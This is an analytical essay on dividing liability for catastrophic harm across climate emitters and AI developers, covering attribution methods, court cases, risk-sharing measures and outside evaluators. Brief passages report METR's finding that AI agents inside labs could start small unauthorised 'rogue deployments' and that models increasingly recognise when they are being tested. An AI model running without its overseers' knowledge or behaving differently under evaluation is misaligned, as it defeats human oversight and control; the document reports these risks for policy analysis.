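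An Illinois bill would protect AI developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", including 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Developers that had published the reports would then owe nothing when ordinary carelessness caused the largest harms.

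### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed nearly the reverse. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable for harm at almost the same thresholds: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models from companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though the amount of computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

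All developers in a "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable, so each could be required to pay for the whole loss. The chain includes the company that built the original model, any that substantially retrained it, and any that released its weights. A developer that pays could then recover from the others based on how much each contributed to causing the harm. Courts would consider how far each developer's work on the model's capabilities led to the harm, how far it shaped the way the model was deployed, and how close its actions were to the harm. These factors do not include carelessness. A developer that releases weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes from any use of them, or of models derived from them, for five years.

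The bill exempts companies that deploy or resell models, cloud providers, suppliers of tools and data, universities and ordinary users, unless they share management with a developer in the chain. Other laws would still apply to them. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Institute argues that small customers can't test or repair the models they buy, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Ramakrishnan would address the evidence problem by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model has obviously malfunctioned. This smaller change would spare a developer that could show it had been careful.

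The blackout would easily meet the bill's thresholds. If Alder and Birch were large enough, both would be strictly liable, however carefully Birch had tested. Dale would be exempt, even though it had dropped the review that would have prevented the blackout, so the families would need to sue it for negligence. Cedar would not be liable because its model played no part.

It is less clear that Alder and Birch would be *jointly* liable under the bill, because a chain of development consists of companies that worked on one model or its predecessors, and Alder and Birch built separate models. Still, a court would probably hold each liable for the whole blackout under the ordinary rule for a single indivisible injury. The bill also counts deaths over a year only across a single developer's models. If two developers' models each killed 60 people in separate accidents, neither developer would reach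 100 deaths. The Institute's second proposal, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat models as products and allow joint liability across the whole supply chain.

Under joint liability, victims can recover only what the liable companies own. If one developer could pay $300 billion and five equally rich ones were also liable, the victims could recover $1.8 trillion, six times as much. Few companies are that rich, so the gain is likely to be less than tenfold. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Gil Friedman (2025) argues that developers should cover one another's unpaid damages even when they had no part in the harm. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Six such developers could pay about a ninth of that. If a catastrophe left no working courts, or nobody alive to sue, they would pay nothing, whether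 each owed the whole loss or only a share.

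## How have shares of climate damage been measured and argued in court?

Researchers have gone further in calculating each contributor's share of climate change than of any other shared harm. As with the twenty-six mills, there are many emitters and most contribute little, but fuel producers have left records of how much they extracted. Scientists use those records to estimate the dollar cost of one company's emissions. Courts have been slower to act on such estimates. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that, as of May 2025, no climate lawsuit anywhere had ended in liability damages.

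### Whose tonne is it?

Most of this research starts from Carbon Majors, a public database of the emissions of the largest producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that covers 180 producers from 1854 to 2023. The producers include investor-owned companies such as ExxonMobil, state companies such as Saudi Aramco, and a few states, such as the former Soviet Union. The compilers multiply the amount each producer extracted by the carbon dioxide and methane that each unit of fuel gives off. The 180 producers account for 75 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1850, or 57 percent of all human emissions once land clearance is included.

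The database attributes to each producer the emissions from burning what it sold, as well as those from extracting it. When a driver burns petrol made from Chevron's oil, the database counts the carbon dioxide as Chevron's. Other researchers have divided the same emissions by country or by individual consumer, and Quilcaille and colleagues describe their approach as a modelling choice.

One objection to leave-one-out shares is that they can count the same damage twice. Suppose a mine sells coal to a power station, and burning it does $100,000 of damage. The coal would have caused no emissions if either company had been absent, so each company's leave-one-out share is the full $100,000. Two courts that charged them separately would collect $200,000. The Shapley value would assign $50,000 to each. Double counting is a good reason not to collect the full amount from both companies, but it doesn't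 show that the mine is the wrong one to charge. It also doesn't affect comparisons between producers, because each lump of coal is mined only once.

### From emissions to dollars

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much extreme heat from each company's emissions cost the world economy between 1991 and 2020. Their method is a but-for test with numbers. For Chevron, it works as follows:

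1. They run a simple climate model on all historical emissions, then run it again without Chevron's carbon dioxide and methane. They repeat this about 1,000 times with different plausible settings. On average, Chevron accounts for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of global warming by 2020.
2. The simple model gives only a global average. They therefore use 80 simulations from full-scale climate models to work out how much hotter each region's five hottest days of the year become as the planet warms.
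3. They apply a *damage function*, a statistical relationship between heat and economic growth that economists estimated from past data. In tropical regions, an extra degree on the five hottest days takes more than one percentage point off growth. The effect is much smaller in temperate regions, and economies recover from it after two or three years.
4. They subtract the losses in the world without Chevron's emissions from the losses in the world with them. Repeating the calculation 10,000 times gives a range as well as an average.

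| Producer | Heat losses, 1991–2020 ($ trillion) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| All 111 producers in the study | 28 | 12–49 |

The five largest figures add up to $9.4 trillion. When Callahan and Mankin remove all five companies at once, the losses fall by about $9 trillion, the same to the nearest trillion. Leave-one-out shares added up to three times the loss or to nothing in the workshop and well examples, but they work here because the damage is nearly proportional to emissions. Each additional percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion in heat losses.

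The damage attributed to a company depends partly on when its carbon was emitted. Between 1920 and 2020, Saudi Aramco's products emitted 17 percent more carbon dioxide than Chevron's, but the damage attributed to Aramco is only about 4 percent higher, because much of its carbon is recent and has had less time to warm the planet.

### When should the counting start?

The amount owed also depends on the year the counting starts, which climate science cannot determine. Callahan and Mankin calculate the losses for a hypothetical emitter responsible for 5 percent of global emissions. The emitter owes $4.2 trillion (90 percent range 1.7 to 7.5) if the counting starts in 1850, and $3.3 trillion (1.4 to 5.8) if it starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first reported accurate projection of global warming. If the counting starts in 1990, around the time a scientific consensus formed, the emitter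 owes $2.5 trillion (1.05 to 4.47), 40 percent less than with the 1850 start.

The choice of start date depends mostly on the legal principle applied. Strict liability favours 1850, because what the company knew is irrelevant. Negligence depends on what the company should have foreseen and when. A later date would also shift the burden between companies, helping Chevron, which was a large emitter early in the twentieth century, more than Aramco or Gazprom.

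### What the critics dispute

Lesser (2025), a fellow at the National Center for Energy Analytics, dismissed the article as advocacy for lawsuits against rich companies. He objected that nobody can observe the harm, that the models behind the estimates are inaccurate, and that penalties would cost the economy far more than they saved. The first objection would rule out every but-for test, since each compares what happened with a world that nobody observed, such as one in which a speeding driver kept to the limit.

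The complaint about accuracy is stronger, though how strong depends on the size of the claim. Even the 99 percent range excludes zero for each of the five largest producers' global totals. But courts usually deal with particular injuries, and the estimates for single events are much less certain. Callahan and Mankin put Chevron's contribution to losses from the 2010 Russian heatwave at $2.8 billion, with a range from a loss of $7.69 billion to a gain of $0.99 billion. For the 2003 French heatwave, the range is $50 million to about $7 billion.

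Callahan and Mankin also leave out the benefits of fossil fuels. They argue that customers have already paid the companies for those benefits, and that a medicine's usefulness doesn't excuse a manufacturer that fails to warn of its side effects. The comparison works well for a lawsuit about concealed dangers, but less well for one that treats selling the fuel as the wrong, because a medicine maker that gives proper warnings usually owes nothing.

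Another weakness is that the calculation assumes other producers would have sold the same amount of oil without Chevron. They would probably have sold more, so emissions would have fallen by less than Chevron's total. A court could reasonably ignore this, since every producer could make the same argument about the others, as every mill owner could. But $1.98 trillion is an estimate of the damage from Chevron's emissions, and is probably more than the world would have gained if Chevron had never existed.

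### Ten thousand times more likely

Quilcaille and colleagues studied how much producers changed heatwaves, rather than what the heat cost. They analysed 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023, taken from an international disaster database. For each heatwave, they estimated how the chance of such heat depends on global temperature and how much each producer had raised that temperature. Producers' emissions accounted for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity. In the 2010s, climate change made the median heatwave 1.68 °C hotter. The 14 largest producers contributed 0.47 °C of that increase, and the other 166 contributed 0.38 °C.

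Probabilities are harder to divide than temperatures because the chance of extreme heat does not rise linearly with warming. Removing one producer's emissions from today's climate therefore gives a different share from adding them to a climate without the other 179 producers. Quilcaille and colleagues average the leave-one-out share and a version of the first-in share. This average equals the Shapley value when there are two parties, and with 180 it is an approximation that takes little computation. They then checked that the contributions added up to the total probability, within the margin of error, and dropped the one heatwave for which they did not.

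They found that even the smallest producer, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. The multiple is large because such heat used to be almost impossible, and it would be a poor basis for dividing the cost of the damage. Suppose the chance of a heatwave rose from one in a billion to one in a hundred. A producer responsible for a thousandth of the increase would have added one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original chance. The same would be true of each of a thousand such producers.

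Scientific American points out that many of the company-level estimates are very uncertain because the most extreme heatwaves are rare. The disaster database's geographic coverage is also uneven, with only 9 of its 226 heatwaves in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. The calculation also omits cooling from the soot and other particles that burning fuel releases, which offsets roughly 10 percent of the fossil fuel sector's contribution.

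Scientists disagree about how far such results settle responsibility. Karsten Haustein, a climate scientist at Leipzig, told Scientific American that researchers can and should allocate blame. Quilcaille, interviewed for Tandon (2025), *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms to 200 ‘more intense’*, sees his role as informing governments and courts, not assigning responsibility. His view describes the work better, because someone else still has to decide whether to attribute emissions to producers or users, and whether to count them from 1850 or 1990.

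### A farmer's claim for 0.38 percent

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, lives below a glacial lake that is growing as the ice melts. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for part of the cost of protecting his house from a flood. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* explains that he asked RWE to pay only a portion equal to its share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, which was 0.38 percent by the end of the case, or about €17,000. The claim relied on a German rule under which whoever is responsible for a threat to a property must reimburse the owner for removing it.

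The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected RWE's main legal defences in May 2025. RWE had argued that its 0.38 percent share of emissions was too small to count. The court said a contribution must be compared with the other contributions, not with the total, and that by this standard RWE was a large emitter. One study ranked it 42nd among the world's carbon majors. The court also held that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s, and that its government permits did not oblige Lliuya to tolerate a threat to his house. The rule Lliuya relied on, unlike negligence, doesn't require the defendant to have acted unlawfully.

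Comparing a company with other emitters is a sensible answer to the argument that each contribution is too small to matter. If courts looked only at percentages, nobody would be liable for a harm with enough contributors, however large the harm was. But the comparison only helps establish who is important enough to sue, and the amount Lliuya claimed was still based on RWE's share of total emissions.

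Lliuya lost because of the evidence about his own house. He had to show a serious threat within 30 years, and the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching the property in that time at 1 percent. His side wanted to multiply that figure by two to four to account for warming destabilising mountainsides. The judges thought the court's experts had already allowed for climate change, and that even a risk of just under 5 percent would be too low.

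In a similar ongoing case, four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have sued the cement company Holcim in Switzerland over its 0.42 percent share of emissions. For claims between states, the International Court of Justice concluded in a July 2025 advisory opinion that an injured state can hold each responsible state to account separately, even though many states have contributed to climate change. The judges thought science could establish each state's share of emissions, but they did not calculate any shares. The injured state would still have to prove a sufficiently direct link between another state's wrongful conduct and its own losses.

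### New York's $75 billion

American states have tried to avoid proving causation case by case. New York's governor signed the Climate Change Superfund Act in December 2024. It would have collected $75 billion for adaptation projects from companies whose fuels produced more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024. The act left state regulators to decide which companies would pay and how much each owed (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*).

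Vermont has a similar law but starts from a simpler calculation. In advice to the state, Mankin describes a company's share as its emissions divided by all fossil fuel emissions from 1995 to 2024. The choice of denominator greatly affects the bill. Suppose climate damage costs a state $100 billion, one company produced 2 percent of all emissions, and the companies covered by the law produced half. If the state divides by all emissions, that company owes $2 billion and the state collects $50 billion in total. If the state divides by the covered companies' emissions instead, it collects the full $100 billion and the same company owes $4 billion. The extra $2 billion pays for emitters outside the law. California did not require the DES makers in court to pay for absent makers in this way.

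Courts have so far decided these cases without ruling on how shares of damage are calculated. West Virginia led 22 states in a lawsuit against New York's law, and business groups brought another. On 31 August 2026, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the law would in effect regulate emissions across state and national borders, and that the federal Clean Air Act and the federal government's control of foreign affairs both bar New York from doing so. In September a second federal judge found that New York had overstepped its authority, according to Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*.

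The same dispute has reached the U.S. Supreme Court. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, are suing Exxon Mobil and Suncor for local climate costs. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026), their claims include nuisance, trespass and conspiracy, based partly on advertising that allegedly misled the public. The main question in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) is whether federal law prevents state-law claims over the effects of global emissions. The justices also asked whether they had jurisdiction to hear the case yet.

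At the hearing on 5 October 2026, the companies' lawyer warned that some 90,000 municipalities could make energy policy by asking juries for catastrophic damages. Boulder's lawyer answered that the city wanted to recover its costs, and that a state can provide a remedy when someone outside it releases a computer virus that does damage within it. ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026) reported that the justices seemed split. Justice Alito did not take part, and a 4–4 tie would let the case continue in Colorado. The Court had not ruled by early December. A decision was expected before summer 2027, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026). Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026) reports that more than two dozen similar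 claims may depend on the ruling.

### From carbon to AI

Whether to attribute harm to the producer or the user is also a question for AI. Alder and Birch supplied the models that Dale Power ran, much as a mine supplies a power station, and attributing the whole blackout to both the supplier and the user would count the harm twice. The choice of start date matters too, since a court might hold a developer responsible for everything its models contributed to, or only for what they did after researchers had demonstrated the danger. The Hamm court's comparison of contributors would also help rebut a developer's claim that its part in a catastrophe was too small to matter.

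The Hamm court's treatment of unlikely events would be much less helpful, because a threshold based only on the likelihood of harm, and not its size, is badly suited to catastrophes. In the earlier example of three developers, the riskiest had a yearly chance of 3 in 10,000 of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. Over 30 years, that chance is about 0.9 percent, slightly below the risk to Lliuya's house. A court that applied the same threshold would not make the developer pay for any precautions in advance, although the expected harm is $30 million a year.

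Climate damage differs most in how it can be measured. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, and the damage is nearly proportional to the tonnes emitted. When harm is proportional, leave-one-out shares, first-in shares and Shapley values all give the same result, so courts have little need to choose between them. In the earlier case, where harm required A and either B or C, the three methods gave different results.

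AI risk has no agreed unit equivalent to a tonne of emissions. Computing power is easy to count, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how readily they help an attacker. AI risk also has no equivalent of the damage function. Economists could estimate what an extra degree costs because many regions have had many hot years, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much harm a given model adds.

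## How large is one AI developer's share of the total risk?

The method used to divide responsibility can change an AI developer's share of the risk tenfold, even if everyone agrees on the total, though it hardly affects an oil company's share of global warming.

Suppose that three identical developers together create a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe, and that the risk would be zero without them. One developer's share of the 12 percentage points could be its leave-one-out share (how much the total would fall without it), its first-in share (the risk it would create alone) or its Shapley value (the average risk it adds across every order in which the three could join).

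### Two industries with the same total

In the first invented case, the developers race one another. One developer alone creates a 2 percent risk, two create 6 percent and three create 12 percent. Each developer's own models add 2 percentage points, and each pair of rivals adds another 2 because they rush each other. Three developers form three pairs, so the total is 6 points from their own models plus 6 from the pairs, or 12 percent.

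In the second case, the developers are substitutes. An attacker needs help from only one capable model, and any of the three will do. One developer alone creates a 10 percent risk, two create 11 percent and three create 12 percent. Nine percentage points of that risk are present if at least one developer offers a capable model, and each developer adds one more point through faults unique to its model.

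| | Race | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from one, two and three developers | 2%, 6%, 12% | 10%, 11%, 12% |
| Leave-one-out share of each | 6 points (sum 18) | 1 point (sum 3) |
| First-in share of each | 2 points (sum 6) | 10 points (sum 30) |
| Shapley value of each | 4 points (sum 12) | 4 points (sum 12) |

In the race, a developer adds 2, 4 or 6 points depending on whether it comes first, second or third, for an average of 4. In the substitution case, it adds 10, 1 or 1, which also averages 4.

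Only the Shapley values add up to 12, so they are the natural choice for dividing a bill. But they don't show what would happen if one developer withdrew. One withdrawal would cut the risk from 12 points to 6 in the race, but only to 11 in the substitution case, where a second withdrawal would still leave 10. A regulator who knew only that each developer's share was 4 points could not tell whether closing one of them was worthwhile.

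How the loss is divided also affects incentives. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and each developer would pay a third of it, each has an expected bill of $4 billion. Assume that a developer's earnings are a fair measure of its benefits. In the race, where each developer adds $6 billion of expected harm by staying, one that earns $5 billion will stay even though it does more harm than good. In the substitution case, where each adds only $1 billion, one that earns $3 billion will close when it should have stayed. Charging each developer its leave-one-out share would lead to the right decision in both cases, but the total collected would be one and a half times the loss in the race and only a quarter of it in the substitution case.

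### What someone would have to estimate

These examples assume that somebody knows the risk for every group of developers. In practice, the hardest part is probably predicting how rivals would respond. If a developer left the race and its engineers and customers moved to the other two, the total risk might fall only to 10 percent, and the developer's leave-one-out share would be 2 points instead of 6. If its departure persuaded the others to slow down, the total might fall to 4 percent, and its share would be 8 points. Callahan and Mankin faced the same problem when they assumed that other oil companies would have sold the same amount without Chevron. The problem is more serious for AI because a developer's effect on the total risk could come mostly from the pressure it puts on its rivals.

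Developers also affect one another through their discoveries. If one finds a cheaper way to train models and the others copy it, part of the risk the others create depends on the first. Anthropic evidently takes this possibility seriously. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

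Methods that a developer discovers but never uses can still add to the risk. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies under a limit on their models would go on making discoveries, which could leak or be stolen. Model weights spread more directly when a developer lets people download them. The developer can't recall the copies, so closing the company tomorrow might remove hardly any of the risk from those models. Its leave-one-out share of *future* risk would then be small, even if it had contributed a great deal to the risk that already existed.

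Some of what a developer does makes its rivals safer. Imagine two developers that each create 5 points of risk. A third creates 2 points itself but publishes safety methods that lower each rival's risk by 1.5. The total is 9 points with all three developers and 10 without the third. The third developer's first-in share is 2 points, its Shapley value is 0.5 and its leave-one-out share is −1, which means the world would be more dangerous without it.

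A safety-minded developer could use this argument to justify building dangerous models, and the argument would sometimes be right. But if the third developer's presence also hurried its rivals, so that each created one extra point of risk, the total would be 11 and its leave-one-out share would be +1. The developer has an interest in people believing the lower estimate. There is still a good reason to credit developers for safety work that helps others. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies do too little safety research, partly because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to competitors.

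A developer can also have very different shares of different catastrophes. Misuse often resembles the substitution case, because an attacker needs only one model with weak safeguards. Loss of control can begin inside a company, with a model that nobody outside has used. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down, and it expected that to change within months. A developer that released nothing would have no share of the public's misuse but could have a large share of the risk of losing control. Estimating its total share would therefore require estimating the two risks separately before adding them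 up.

### Compute, perplexity and customers

Because these estimates are difficult, a court or regulator would be tempted to divide the risk according to something easier to measure. The obvious candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The Future of Life Institute's model bill already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which companies it covers.

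Compute is a poor guide to capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The model bill would not cover a company that never exceeded 10²⁶ operations, however capable its models were. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

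A lower threshold would cover more developers, but it would not help divide the risk among them. If two developers have equally dangerous models and one trained its model with a third of the other's compute, a division by compute would assign 25 percent of the risk to the efficient developer and 75 percent to its rival. Developers also usually keep their compute figures secret. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among serving customers, making models more capable and other research, and that independent auditors check the reports. These reports would at least distinguish a company that mostly serves customers from one that puts nearly all of its compute into building the next model.

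Another candidate is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to use perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his proposal at length. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though this let competitors see where the company stood.

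Kaplan accepts that perplexity is an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it alone. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Two developers whose models have equal perplexity could therefore have very different products. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much difference the later stages make. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose about half as fast as they did among the most capable downloadable models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading companies' closed models.

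Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives that letter a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, and by this measure it would look harmless. An auditor would notice this crude trick but might miss a subtler one, and a developer whose bill depended on the figure would have a strong reason to look for one.

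Testing what finished models can do avoids some of these problems, but outsiders can normally test only the models that companies release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model from November 2026 scored well above the company's best public one. Capability also differs from risk, because a capability score ignores safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

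Revenue and user numbers are the easiest measures to obtain and probably the worst guides to catastrophic risk. A company with 100 million customers who write emails may create less risk than a company with a thousand customers, one of whom is building a weapon. Like market shares, these figures also miss free and internal-only models. Revenue does show who could afford to pay, but that is a separate question from how much risk each developer created.

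For misuse, the best available measure is probably how much a model helps an attacker while the model's safeguards are in place. None of these measures includes the pressure a developer puts on its rivals, which accounts for half the risk in the race case.

### Small additions to a growing total

Some developers have written rules for themselves that depend on what other companies do. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of its most capable models. Under the "marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, OpenAI could lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly, and it would have to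 remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed something similar, on the reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small.

A sensible argument for such clauses is that if dangerous help is already freely available, a developer that withholds it loses customers and protects almost nobody. In the substitution case, a developer that withdrew would remove only 1 of the 12 points.

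The problem is that all three developers can correctly make this argument. Together they would accept responsibility for 3 of the 12 points, leaving nobody responsible for the other 9. The first developer to release a model added 10 points, and would have failed any reasonable test at the time. But once the other two have released theirs, it can truthfully say that its own model now adds only one.

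The total can also grow over time without anyone failing the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes experiments in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model, to measure how much the model increases their success rate. The result depends on what the novices without the model are allowed to use. Suppose 5 in 100 succeed with the internet alone, and developers promise not to release any model that adds more than 5 successes to what people could already achieve. Four companies in turn release models that raise the number to 9, 13, 17 and 21. Each company keeps its promise because its model adds 4 successes, but the success rate more than quadruples.

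If every company had to compare its model with the internet alone, the second model would fail, because it adds 8. A fixed baseline therefore stops the total from rising gradually, as long as every company accepts it. If one company ignores it, the others must still hold back models that would add little to the existing danger. A marginal test resembles a leave-one-out share and a fixed baseline resembles a first-in share, so it isn't surprising that neither works well alone.

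The condition about *overall* risk in OpenAI's clause is more promising, but the company itself decided whether it had met the condition. The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer is much weaker. It would let every company lower its safeguards as the least careful one did, provided each stayed slightly more protective. A marginal test that measures only how much a model helps an attacker also leaves out competitive pressure. In the race case, it would count each developer's own 2 points but not the other 4 that its departure would remove.

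Limits on the whole industry would deal with this better. Pachocki has proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Someone would still need to check whether the companies had kept the promise.

### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators working inside the companies can already see much more than the public. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic considers some information too sensitive to publish, including details of its compute and training, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

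This kind of access can expose weak reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found that the company's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

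OpenAI has given its evaluators less access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but it can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Both groups can say publicly when such restrictions have affected their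 conclusions.

Even an evaluator with unlimited access to one company could not work out its share of the total risk, because some of the evidence may be at other companies. For example, emails at Alder could show that Cedar's release date had shortened Alder's testing, but an evaluator at Cedar would probably find no trace of this. Another problem is that METR describes risks as "low" or "very low", which may be as precise as the evidence allows but is too imprecise for calculating a company's percentage of the total.

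METR's study of four companies came closest to covering an industry. Each company showed METR its most capable internal models and other private information, and none had the right to approve the final report. But any of them could have left the study without the public knowing, and no Chinese developer took part. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because its work depends on good relations with them.

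METR (2025) had earlier set out a plan to combine assessments of individual companies into regular public reports on whether the industry as a whole poses a significant risk of losing control of AI. Such reports could show that the total risk was too high even when each company's contribution looked small. To divide that total among the companies, METR would have to publish the comparisons it has so far avoided.

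## How can a loss too large to sue for be charged in advance?

Even a rich developer could be judgment-proof after a large enough catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but a court could collect at most $300 billion, so the developer's expected bill is only $300 million a year. If removing the risk took $1 billion a year, the developer would not do it just to avoid lawsuits.

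Insurance can't cover a gap of that size. Trout estimates that the most cover any company can buy is about $20 billion. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). The company's insurance had not fully paid for even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

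Lawsuits are also slow. The last litigation over the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania ended in 2003. A manager choosing a release date this month has little reason to worry about a bill that may arrive 24 years later.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would probably come from disasters after which nobody could collect damages, because the companies responsible would be bankrupt, the legal system would have stopped working, or no one would be left alive. If he is right, making lawsuits easier to win would leave most of the risk unchanged.

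### A price on added risk

The textbook remedy is to charge for the risk before anything happens. Each developer pays the size of the loss multiplied by the probability of catastrophe that it adds. A developer that adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would owe $1 billion a year. It could never pay $10 trillion, but it could probably afford $1 billion. Halving the risk it adds would save it $500 million a year. Economists call this charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

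The charges rarely add up to the expected loss. In the earlier examples, the expected loss was $12 billion, but the charges would total $18 billion in the race and $3 billion in the substitution case.

Collecting too much is not a serious problem, because the government can keep the extra $6 billion. Collecting too little matters if the money is meant for victims. Raising the missing $9 billion from the developers could close companies that do more good than harm, so taxpayers should pay it instead.

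### What nuclear operators pay

The best-known pooled scheme covers American nuclear power. Many people argued in the 1950s that nobody would build commercial reactors without a limit on liability, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money for one accident would build up:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
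|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, bringing all the layers to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

A *retrospective premium* is a payment that a reactor owner makes only after an accident, including one at somebody else's plant. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full amount could take almost seven years. No accident has yet cost the public more than the private insurance covered, so owners have never had to pay these premiums.

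The Act also *channels* liability, putting all of it on the reactor's owner. The owner must pay whatever damages courts award to the public, even if a supplier's mistake caused the accident, and after a severe release it must give up most of its legal defences. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and insurers can put all their capacity into one large policy instead of dividing it among every company in the supply chain.

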